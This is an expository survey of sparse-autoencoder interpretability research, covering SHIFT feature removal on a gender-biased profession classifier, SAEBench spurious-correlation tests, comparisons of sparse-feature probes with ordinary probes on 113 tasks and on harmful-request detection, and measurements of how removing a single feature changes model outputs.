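Matched pairs of requests showed that the probes for harm had partly learned wording. Sometimes no such pairs are available, because every training example with a given label also has the unwanted cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025, first released in 2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues tried to repair a classifier in this situation by removing features that a person judged irrelevant, a procedure they call SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming).

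### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Profession and gender therefore divided the biographies in the same way, and a difference-of-means probe for profession would have had exactly the same direction as one for gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

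The researchers trained one classifier on Pythia-70M and one on Gemma-2-2B. Each was a logistic regression probe on the residual stream, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. On the balanced set, the Pythia classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time. If "nurse" counts as a guess of "female", it got the gender right 87.4% of the time.

These two figures show how the classifier behaves when the cues conflict. Let A be its accuracy on profession for male professors and female nurses, and C its accuracy for female professors and male nurses. In the second group, a right answer on profession is a wrong one on gender, so

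profession accuracy = (A + C)/2

gender accuracy = (A + 1 − C)/2

Solving these gives an A of about 99% and a C of about 25%. When the cues conflicted, the classifier followed gender three times out of four.

### Estimating what each feature does

The researchers used a separate SAE for each attention layer, each MLP and the residual stream after each layer. The part of an activation that an SAE doesn't reconstruct, called its error, stays in the calculation, so using the SAEs doesn't change the classifier's output.

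Let m be the classifier's loss on a biography, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. The effect of a feature is the change in m when its strength a is set to zero:

effect = m(strength 0) − m(strength a)

If removing a feature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, its effect is 0.41 (using natural logarithms). Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for each feature, and the Pythia SAEs have hundreds of thousands. The quick estimate multiplies the slope of m by the change in strength:

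effect ≈ slope × (0 − a)

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features at once, but the estimate can be poor where m is curved. For example, if m were (a − 2)² and the feature's strength a were 2, the slope would be 0 and so would the estimate, although removing the feature would raise m by 4. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope at ten evenly spaced strengths. In this example, the average slope at strengths 0, 0.2, 0.4, …, 1.8 is −2.2, which gives an estimate of 4.4. Averaging mattered most in early layers, where the single-slope estimate was often too low.

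"Sparse Feature Circuits" adds up each feature's effects over the tokens in a biography, averages the totals over biographies and keeps the features with large effects, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. A similar calculation estimates how much of one feature's effect passes through another. The resulting network of features, errors and connections is called a sparse feature circuit.

To check that such circuits explain behaviour, the researchers found circuits for choosing between verb forms such as "has" and "have". They replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 100 features and errors preserved most of the preference in Pythia, and about 500 did in Gemma. Preserving half of it with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison is biased in favour of features, because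 each error is a whole vector and can contain a lot of information. Removing the residual stream errors badly disrupted both models.

### Choosing features and removing them

SHIFT needs only the list of features, not the connections between them. For each feature, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most and looked at which output tokens it made more likely. They removed a feature that was active on words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept one that was active on "nurse" and "RN". In all, they removed 55 of the 67 features in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma by setting their strengths to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, using activations from the edited model.

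The table shows accuracy on the balanced set, in percent. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 on gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four combinations of profession and gender.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
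| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
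| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

In both models, SHIFT with retraining matched the profession accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. In Gemma, the removal alone also damaged information about profession, and retraining repaired the damage.

Retraining is also a demanding test of the removal, because a retrained probe can often recover information after an ablation, and gender still predicted every training label. Gender accuracy nevertheless stayed at about 52%. Some gender information may remain, but the probe could no longer easily use it to fit the training data.

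The researchers had planned to apply SHIFT to neurons too, but they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the balanced data to pick the neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy. In Pythia, removing these neurons helped much less than removing features did, and in Gemma it made the classifier worse because they also helped identify the profession.

The concept bottleneck method represents each biography by its similarity to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "faculty", and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers. Like SHIFT, it needs no balanced data, and on Gemma it did better than the version of SHIFT that skips retraining. But someone has to specify in advance everything the classifier may use, whereas SHIFT starts from what the classifier already uses.

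### What the person did and didn't need

Most methods for correcting a classifier require examples labelled for the unwanted cue as well as for the class. This is true of all but one of the methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). A probe trained on the male professors and female nurses can't supply the cue labels, because gender and profession coincide in its training data. With SHIFT, a person can separate the two by reading the features, even without knowing beforehand what the cue is. Removing the features a person chose worked at least as well in Pythia as removing features chosen with balanced data, and only slightly less well in Gemma.

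SHIFT still needs information that separates gender from profession, and general text may supply it. The SAEs learned their features from general text, which includes female professors and male nurses, and the researchers also used general text to interpret the features. In *Hard DBIC*, a web forum exchange, one participant argued that this text reintroduces examples on which the biased and unbiased classifiers would disagree. A SHIFT researcher replied that he strongly expected the features to be about as interpretable on the biased biographies alone. If so, interpreting the features doesn't require general text, but the SAEs were still trained on it. It is therefore safer to claim only that SHIFT needs no *labelled* data that separates gender from profession.

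The procedure also depends on having features that people can interpret. People rated the interpretability of Pythia's most influential features for this task at 81.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. The raters came from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have given different ratings. The researchers who decided what to remove had planted the gender cue themselves, which made it easier to recognise. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between people and between tasks.

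In the Gemma experiment, many layers gave equally accurate classifiers on the biased data, so the researchers used the balanced data to choose between them. They picked the layer where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They also left out features active mainly on the start-of-text token, which can have large effects but are hard to interpret. The experiments on massive activations showed that features near the top of an ablation ranking aren't always reproducible, so a person could spend time judging features that another SAE wouldn't contain.

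### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on a web forum, argues that the Bias in Bios task is too simple to validate SHIFT. Many of the influential features in Pythia detect gendered pronouns and names, so deleting those words from the biographies might work as well. The post tests this by training a classifier on another model's token vectors, before any layer has processed them. Trained on biased data without the gender-related tokens, the classifier was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data. A classifier trained on unbiased data scored 89%. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that removing features has little advantage over deleting tokens here once someone knows the cue.

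SHIFT might reveal a cue that nobody has noticed, which word deletion can't do. But an experiment with a planted cue is a weak test of discovery, and there are simpler ways to spot such cues. A better test would use a cue that isn't tied to particular words and that the person judging the features doesn't know about.

### From procedure to benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT to compare SAEs. They used one SAE at the layer the classifier reads, so a feature's effect on the classifier is easy to calculate. If v is the feature's direction and w the classifier's weight vector, its score is

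(v·w) × (average strength in one class − average strength in the other)

If v·w is 0.5 and the feature has an average strength of 3 for nurses and 1 for professors, it scores 1. A feature with the same average strength in both classes scores 0.

In one version, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaced the human judge. After the researchers adjusted its instructions, its agreement with their own labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate agreement, even though both concepts are familiar. But SAEs' results with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so the judge's decisions mattered less for comparing SAEs than they would for repairing a real classifier.

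The version in Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, has no judge at all. It is called spurious correlation removal. The test trains a second probe to predict the unwanted cue, then removes the features that score highest for that probe, usually 20. There are eight pairs of classes, four of professions with gender as the cue and four of Amazon product categories with the reviewer's sentiment as the cue. The result is

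(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label − accuracy before)

By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma. But the benchmark selects features using labels for the cue, which SHIFT was unusual in not needing. It therefore tests how well an SAE separates two known concepts, not whether a person could find an unknown one.

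Matryoshka SAEs gave the best results on Gemma-2-2B but didn't have this advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M. They learn broad and specific features together because small parts of the dictionary are required to rebuild the activation on their own. ReLU SAEs, the original type, did worst on Gemma. The type of SAE that rebuilt activations most accurately wasn't the one that separated concepts best.

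In most types of SAE, scores fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They also fell in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with up to a million features. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary splits a concept such as gender into many narrower features, so removing a few leaves the rest in place. They report that removing more features did not generally eliminate the decline. Splitting would give a person using SHIFT more features to read and more chances to miss one.

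Later researchers have mostly used the task to compare SAEs, not to repair classifiers in larger models. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to combinations of SAEs, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new training method beat the standard one on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level tested. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used the professor and nurse task to test SAEs specialised for a particular subject area. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for a general SAE. However, the paper chose features automatically, using balanced data, while its figures for the general SAE are identical to those in the original Pythia experiment, where people chose the features. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the features were chosen.

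### Features built from labels

When the relevant concepts are known, researchers can build features for them directly and judge SAEs against those features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on which name appears once, which name is repeated, and which comes first.

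Their supervised dictionary has one feature for each value of each property. The feature for "Mary" as the single name is the average activation over all sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then approximately

overall average + single-name feature + repeated-name feature + order feature

Each of these features is either fully present or absent, unlike an SAE feature. To change "Mary" to "Mike" inside the model, the researchers subtract the "Mary" feature and add the "Mike" feature, as in the experiments that changed the character count.

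They compared these dictionaries with SAEs by replacing activations with reconstructions of them to see whether the model could still do the task, editing one property to see whether the answer changed accordingly, and checking whether the features' descriptions matched their effects. Some SAEs trained on sentences from the task could edit the properties about as well as the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on general text, the kind that SHIFT uses, also contained interpretable features for the task, but the paper doesn't make the same claim about editing with them. The researchers also found that SAEs tend to split what looks like one concept into many features.

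A supervised dictionary takes a lot of work to build for each task, and the result depends heavily on choosing the right properties. It would also fail on the biased biographies, where the average for women and the average for nurses are the same vector.

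## Sparse features against ordinary probes on 113 tasks

The biography experiment used sparse features to remove a concept from a classifier, but they might also help a classifier detect one. A probe on raw activations can easily fit accidents of a small or flawed training set. If SAE features are the model's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should make fewer such mistakes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They looked for an advantage in four settings where probes usually struggle: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

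### Building a probe from a few features

The tasks include recognising basketball players' names, front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and happy tweets. The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The SAEs came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features.

For each feature i, the researchers calculated

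D_i = |average strength in positive examples − average strength in negative examples|

They kept the k features with the largest D, where k was usually 16 or 128. They then fitted a logistic regression to the strengths of those features, with a penalty on the total size of the weights.

A feature with an average strength of 4 for basketball players and 1 for other athletes has a D of 3. A feature with a strength of 0.5 for every basketball player and 0 for every other athlete separates the classes perfectly, but its D is only 0.5. Selecting by D therefore favours features with large strengths, and a small k can leave out a weak but reliable one.

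The competing methods all used raw activations. They were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

### Choosing a probe without seeing the test data

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who trains several probes and keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data, which are examples set aside for this choice. They compared the chosen probe's test AUC with and without SAE probes among the options. They call this method the "quiver of arrows".

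Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The practitioner picks the SAE probe, so having it available lowers the test result by 0.02. If the ordinary probe had scored 0.93 on validation data, the practitioner would have picked it, and having the SAE probe available would not have changed the test result.

Picking the best SAE on the test data would overstate how well SAE probes perform. If ten probes all have a true AUC of 0.90, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.01, the highest measured AUC will typically be about 0.915. Gemma Scope contains many SAEs, so SAE probes could appear to beat ordinary probes just because more of them were tried.

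The researchers used average test results under standard conditions to choose the SAEs and values of k, which slightly favours the SAE probes. They chose layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there, which may give the ordinary probes an advantage. Including several SAE probes also makes it more likely that one will win on validation data by luck and then do badly on the test. But SAE probes also did worse on average when the researchers compared them directly with ordinary probes.

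### Results in five conditions

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced examples) | Choice on validation data | Chosen in 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight average loss |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Choice on validation data | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Choice on validation data | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
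| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful average gain at any level |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with altered test examples | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed direct comparisons because the validation data were no longer a good guide to the test data.

In the difficult conditions, the practitioner picked SAE probes in up to 40 tasks. With very few examples, these choices are weak evidence of the probes' quality, because several methods often had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The overall result was the same for Llama-3.1-8B in the first four conditions, though SAE probes did clearly better in a few tasks.

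AUC rose with k in almost every task, usually smoothly, which we would not expect if one or two features matched each concept. SAEs with more active features per token also gave better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. Newer types of SAE did slightly better than older ones, but the differences among the eight types were not statistically significant.

### Features that don't generalise

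The most surprising losses of sparse-feature probes to ordinary probes were on shifted data, where a probe built from real concepts should have had its clearest advantage. Two of the eight shifted-data tasks used existing, harder tests of grammar and logical reasoning. For the others, the researchers changed the language of the text, altered how names were written, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

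One task was to detect the phrase "living room". An SAE feature described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. They checked the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature was most active in English and inactive in French, so its description was broader than what it detected.

The probes might also have used features with only an accidental connection to the task. To test this, the researchers took the top eight features for each of three tasks where SAE probes had done badly. One language model described the features, and another, OpenAI's o1, ranked them by relevance. The researchers then kept only the highest-ranked ones.

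Pruning eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. The paper's text also reports an increase of 0.077 for the third task, identifying politicians, but this was almost certainly a decrease, because the paper concludes that the task needs all eight features and the appendix describes the pruning as a failure.

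o1's ranking wasn't very reliable. For "living room", it ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last of the eight, but that feature had the highest AUC in French, 0.648. The rank correlation between o1's order and the French AUCs is 0.17, or 0.75 without that feature. Even where pruning helped, the gain was far smaller than the drop from 0.99 to 0.64, so accidental features explain little of the failure.

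### Finding faults in the datasets

Another possible advantage of SAE probes is that a person can read what their features respond to. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The researchers found they could have discovered this without an SAE, because an ordinary probe run over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text also responded most strongly to punctuation.

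In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammar, one feature was active on sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which the dataset labels as grammatical. Logistic regression also flagged this sentence and others like it. To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences. The models' majority vote differed from the original label in 25% of cases.

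The single feature was less influenced by the wrong labels, but it wasn't more accurate at classifying grammaticality overall. On the quarter of relabelled sentences whose labels were disputed, it was more accurate than a 128-feature SAE probe, which in turn beat logistic regression. On all the relabelled sentences, the three had about the same accuracy, so a probe that did better on the disputed quarter must have done worse on the other three-quarters, by about a third as much.

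### Studies that favoured sparse features

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Two studies from 2025 also found advantages for SAE probes.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2 models to detect harmful prompts, toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They added up each feature's strength over all the tokens in a text, then set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on all these ones and zeros often beat both a word-frequency classifier and a probe on the last token.

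The measure was macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the classes. Scores exceeded 0.8 and averaged above 0.85 for the larger models. Classifiers for toxic text did best when trained and tested in the same language, with an F1 above 0.99 for English. Classifiers trained on English did only moderately worse in other languages, so at least some of the useful features were not tied to English as the "living room" feature was.

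*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) compares ways to monitor GPT-4o for harassment, violence and false answers, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The SAE had 512,000 features. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text (max-pooling) and trained a probe on the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the classes.

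These probes generally beat probes on the raw activation at the last token. The exception was classifying sentiment with little training data, probably because the last token already summarises a review's sentiment and the other tokens mostly add noise. Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English text or on conversations and tested them on other kinds of text. SAE probes that matched ordinary probes on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data in two of four cases.

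A third method, prompted probing, did better with little data and usually generalised well. It adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and applies a probe to the activation just before the answer. This requires running the model again on the text, while an SAE probe can reuse activations already computed. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend SAE probes when there isn't enough compute for a second run. They also mention that a much smaller model, trained specifically for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly outperformed their best methods.

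### Pooling, thresholds and baselines

All three studies that favoured SAEs combined features from the whole text, while the main 113-task experiments used only the last token. Max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each entry across tokens, suits SAE features because a high value at any token suggests that the property occurs somewhere in the text. It suits raw activations much less because it can produce a direction that no token had. For example, two tokens with activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3) give (3, 3). Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling made their ordinary probes worse.

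A fairer ordinary probe learns which tokens to use. For activations x_t, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two vectors, q and v, and computed

score = Σ a_t (v·x_t), where a_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ exp(q·x_s)

The weights a_t add up to 1, as in an attention head. If three tokens have q·x values of 0, 2 and 0, and v·x values of 1, 5 and −1, the weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the score is 3.9. A probe that applied the same v to only the last token would give −1.

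The researchers counted how often SAE probes won against different ordinary probes:

| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

A comparison like the one in the middle row can make SAEs look much more useful than they are, because only the SAE probe uses the whole text. However, the three percentages are based on few tasks. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but its detailed results list 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those.

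Neither Gallifant and colleagues nor Tillman and Mossing included an attention-pooled probe. Their results show that SAE features combine information from many tokens well, but not that they are better than a raw-activation probe that also combines information across tokens.

Gallifant and colleagues also found that replacing feature strengths with ones and zeros helped, while Kantamneni and colleagues found that it hurt. The difference may come from how the strengths are combined across tokens before the replacement. A feature with a strength of 0.5 on each of 40 tokens has a total of 20, and so does one with a strength of 10 on each of two tokens. With a threshold of 1, both totals become 1, which removes much of the effect of text length. After max-pooling, the same features have values of 0.5 and 10, which the threshold turns into 0 and 1. Gallifant and colleagues also gave their classifier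 the whole dictionary, while Kantamneni and colleagues gave their probe only 128 features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that pooling cannot explain the whole disagreement because the two conflicting studies both examined it. They conclude that the choice of baseline clearly matters, but that measuring how much of the disagreement it explains would require the same model, data, features and classifier on both sides.

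### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In an informal 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe training probes for a task of more obvious practical importance, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on about 4,000 requests, some with jailbreaks added, then tested them on different datasets and new jailbreaks.

They also disguised some examples in the other direction. For instance, they made a harmful request harmless by having the user ask only for it to be repeated in capital letters. A probe therefore could not succeed just by recognising dangerous words, which makes this test harder than many of the harm-probe tests described earlier.

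An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. In the original SAEs, no single feature came close to fitting the training set. Probes using a moderate number of SAE features, up to about 20, were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost relevant information. The team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, the AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data. This probe put about 5% of the new pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 0.1% for the ordinary probe. After the extra training on chats, the AUC on the new data still fell by 0.039.

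The team offers several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. Its dictionary may also represent accidental cues just as well as relevant ones, so restricting the probe to a few features wouldn't steer it toward the relevant ones.

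SAEs did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the training data. The team inspected the features and found that only the harmless examples contained questions. It corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The corrections also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed. The team thinks it might never have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, though Kantamneni and colleagues had used linear probes to find similar faults.

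After these results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and turned to other work, such as comparing models before and after training. The probe results were only one reason. Other groups had found that SAEs were no better than simpler methods at steering models or removing knowledge, and SAEs' successes seemed to involve fairly narrow tasks. The team kept SAEs as a tool and expected them to remain useful for investigating unexplained behaviour. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, from the team behind the 113-task comparison, similarly distinguishes between current SAEs and possible future versions.

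### Missing features and new combinations

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) gives some support to the idea that SAEs miss relevant concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial activations from known features and trained four types of SAE on them. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Activations in language models may have a different structure, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong.

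Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily lead to better probes, either. Delisle and Tan cite an experiment in which rescaling activations to give every principal component equal variance made SAE reconstructions less accurate but improved sparse probing.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs can both fail when known concepts appear in new combinations. In the earlier example of three feature directions in a plane, suppose only one feature is active at a time, at strength 1. A probe along the first direction then scores 1 when that feature is active and −0.5 when another is, so a boundary at 0.25 separates the two cases perfectly.

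Suppose the first feature is active at strength 1 and the second at strength 2. The probe's score is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so it misses the first feature. An SAE feature with the same encoder direction and no positive offset would also be inactive. But if we search for the non-negative combination of the three directions that reproduces the activation with the lowest total strength, we get exactly 1, 2 and 0.

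The paper proposes replacing an SAE's single-step encoder with this kind of search, called sparse coding, run on each activation. The argument applies when there are more features than dimensions and the dictionary contains the right directions. In a language model, nobody knows the true features or how many there are, so researchers cannot check the recovered strengths in the same way.

### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

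A different response is that detection was the wrong use for SAEs. In *Position*, a paper on how SAEs should be used, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks that start with a concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks meant to find one, such as working out what makes people click on a headline. They argue that the negative results concern known concepts, while SAEs have done well at suggesting unknown ones, such as topics that predict whether people click on a headline or which party a politician giving a speech belongs to.

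They attribute the poor detection results partly to the fact that an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation. But when training data are limited, a probe with less information can still generalise better if the missing information was misleading. This was the reason for testing SAEs on scarce and flawed data.

In a web forum discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the biography experiment, questioned whether sparse probing tests the quality of an SAE. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe that uses only a few features might not generalise better than an ordinary one. A DeepMind researcher replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Another participant suggested that the model might have its own concept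 that is close to, but not the same as, harmful intent as defined by the labels. An SAE that captured this concept would do badly on the labels but might better predict whether the model will refuse.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person decide which features a classifier may use, as in the biography experiment. He thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolate it. In the pruning experiment, a language model made a similar judgment about features, which helped only a little. One participant doubted that people would often lack such data if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpreting the model.

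## What changes when a single sparse feature is removed

An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, but the feature's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and the model's later layers. Most feature labels come from the texts that activate a feature, so they describe what it detects and may not describe its effect on the output. Anyone who removes a feature because of its label assumes that the label also describes that effect.

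### Tracking the input or shaping the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly track patterns in the text, from output features, which push the model toward particular words. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. To find the words a feature might promote, they applied the model's final matrix to the feature's direction and listed the 20 tokens with the highest logits.

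A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers ran the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", greatly strengthened the feature and computed

(1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. They then subtracted the same quantity for the unmodified model, which is usually close to zero. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers the score by only 0.4%. In practice, the score is close to p.

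One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", and its list consists of forms of that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Steering with this feature, which means adding it while the model generates text, didn't introduce the concept at moderate strengths. At a high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 has a list of forms of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent description of a girl with messy hair.

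In the first half of both models, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and the reverse was true in the last third. Features between these two regions tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that commonly follow the top word in their list. For example, one feature whose top word was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

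Output scores helped find features for steering. Without selection, a 20-token continuation contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. Among features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Selecting features at random made no difference. This test favours the output score, because the test and the score both count the same 20 tokens.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

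A single neutral prompt can't show whether a feature has the same effect everywhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this in Gemma-2-2B with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They took up to 64 contexts in which a feature was active, removed it after layer 12 and recorded how every logit changed. For feature j in context c, the change is

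Δ_j(c) = logits(D(z − z_j e_j)) − logits(D(z))

Here z is the list of all feature strengths, z_j e_j is the part that belongs to feature j, and D is the SAE's decoder. "Logits" denotes the model's output after we patch the result into the model and run the remaining layers on that context.

The baseline is the SAE's reconstruction, D(z), because the original activation also contains everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose the logit for "France" is 10 with the original activation, 9 with the reconstruction and 8.5 with the feature removed from the reconstruction. The feature contributed 0.5. A comparison with the original would give 1.5, of which 1 is reconstruction error. That error varies between contexts, so it could make a consistent effect look inconsistent. With this baseline, however, both runs differ slightly from the model's normal behaviour.

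Removing a feature always shifts the activation in the same direction, by a distance that depends on the feature's strength. If the effect on the logits changes direction between contexts, the later layers must therefore be responsible. To measure how much the direction varies, Hoang and colleagues scale each Δ to length 1 and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts.

Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of three words, "apple", "car" and "chair". Each entry shows how removing a feature changes the three logits:

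| Context | Consistent feature | Scattered feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, 1, 0) | (−4, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−6, 2, 0) | (0, −4, 0) |
| 3 | (−3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, −4) |
| Average cosine | 0.98 | 0 |

The consistent feature always supports "apple", though by different amounts. The scattered one could be a copying feature that supports whichever word the model is about to copy. It may be just as important to the model, but no single direction describes its effect.

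Hoang and colleagues say that a feature's effects share one direction only if the average cosine between pairs of effects from different contexts is at least 0.80. If this average is C over many contexts, the individual effects have an average cosine of about √C with their mean direction, or about 0.89 at the threshold. Features below the threshold can still have effects that follow a simple pattern. These effects may point in opposite directions along one line, form a few clusters, or stay within a subspace of up to eight dimensions, and Hoang and colleagues check for each of these patterns.

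### Stored facts and copying

The researchers compared features for stored facts with features for operations. To find the fact features, they trained a mask to select those that could change a city's country inside the model, for example placing Paris in Japan, without changing other attributes such as the city's language. To find the operation features, they used four tasks in which the prompt sets the rule: copying the word that followed an earlier random sequence, applying labels given in the prompt, completing rules about invented categories, and translating words after a few examples. Translation also draws on stored knowledge. A feature qualified if it was active just before the answer in at least 90% of a task's examples.

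The selected operation features affect the model's accuracy. Before any ablation, the model answered every example in the labelling test correctly. Removing nine selected TopK features together lowered its accuracy to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average.

The table covers features with at least eight usable contexts. "A few dimensions" includes features with a steady average effect plus variation in a few dimensions. An operation feature selected for two tasks counts twice.

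| SAE type | Fact features | One direction | A few dimensions | Operation features | One direction | A few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) | 135 | 0 | 1 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) | 50 | 1 | 1 |
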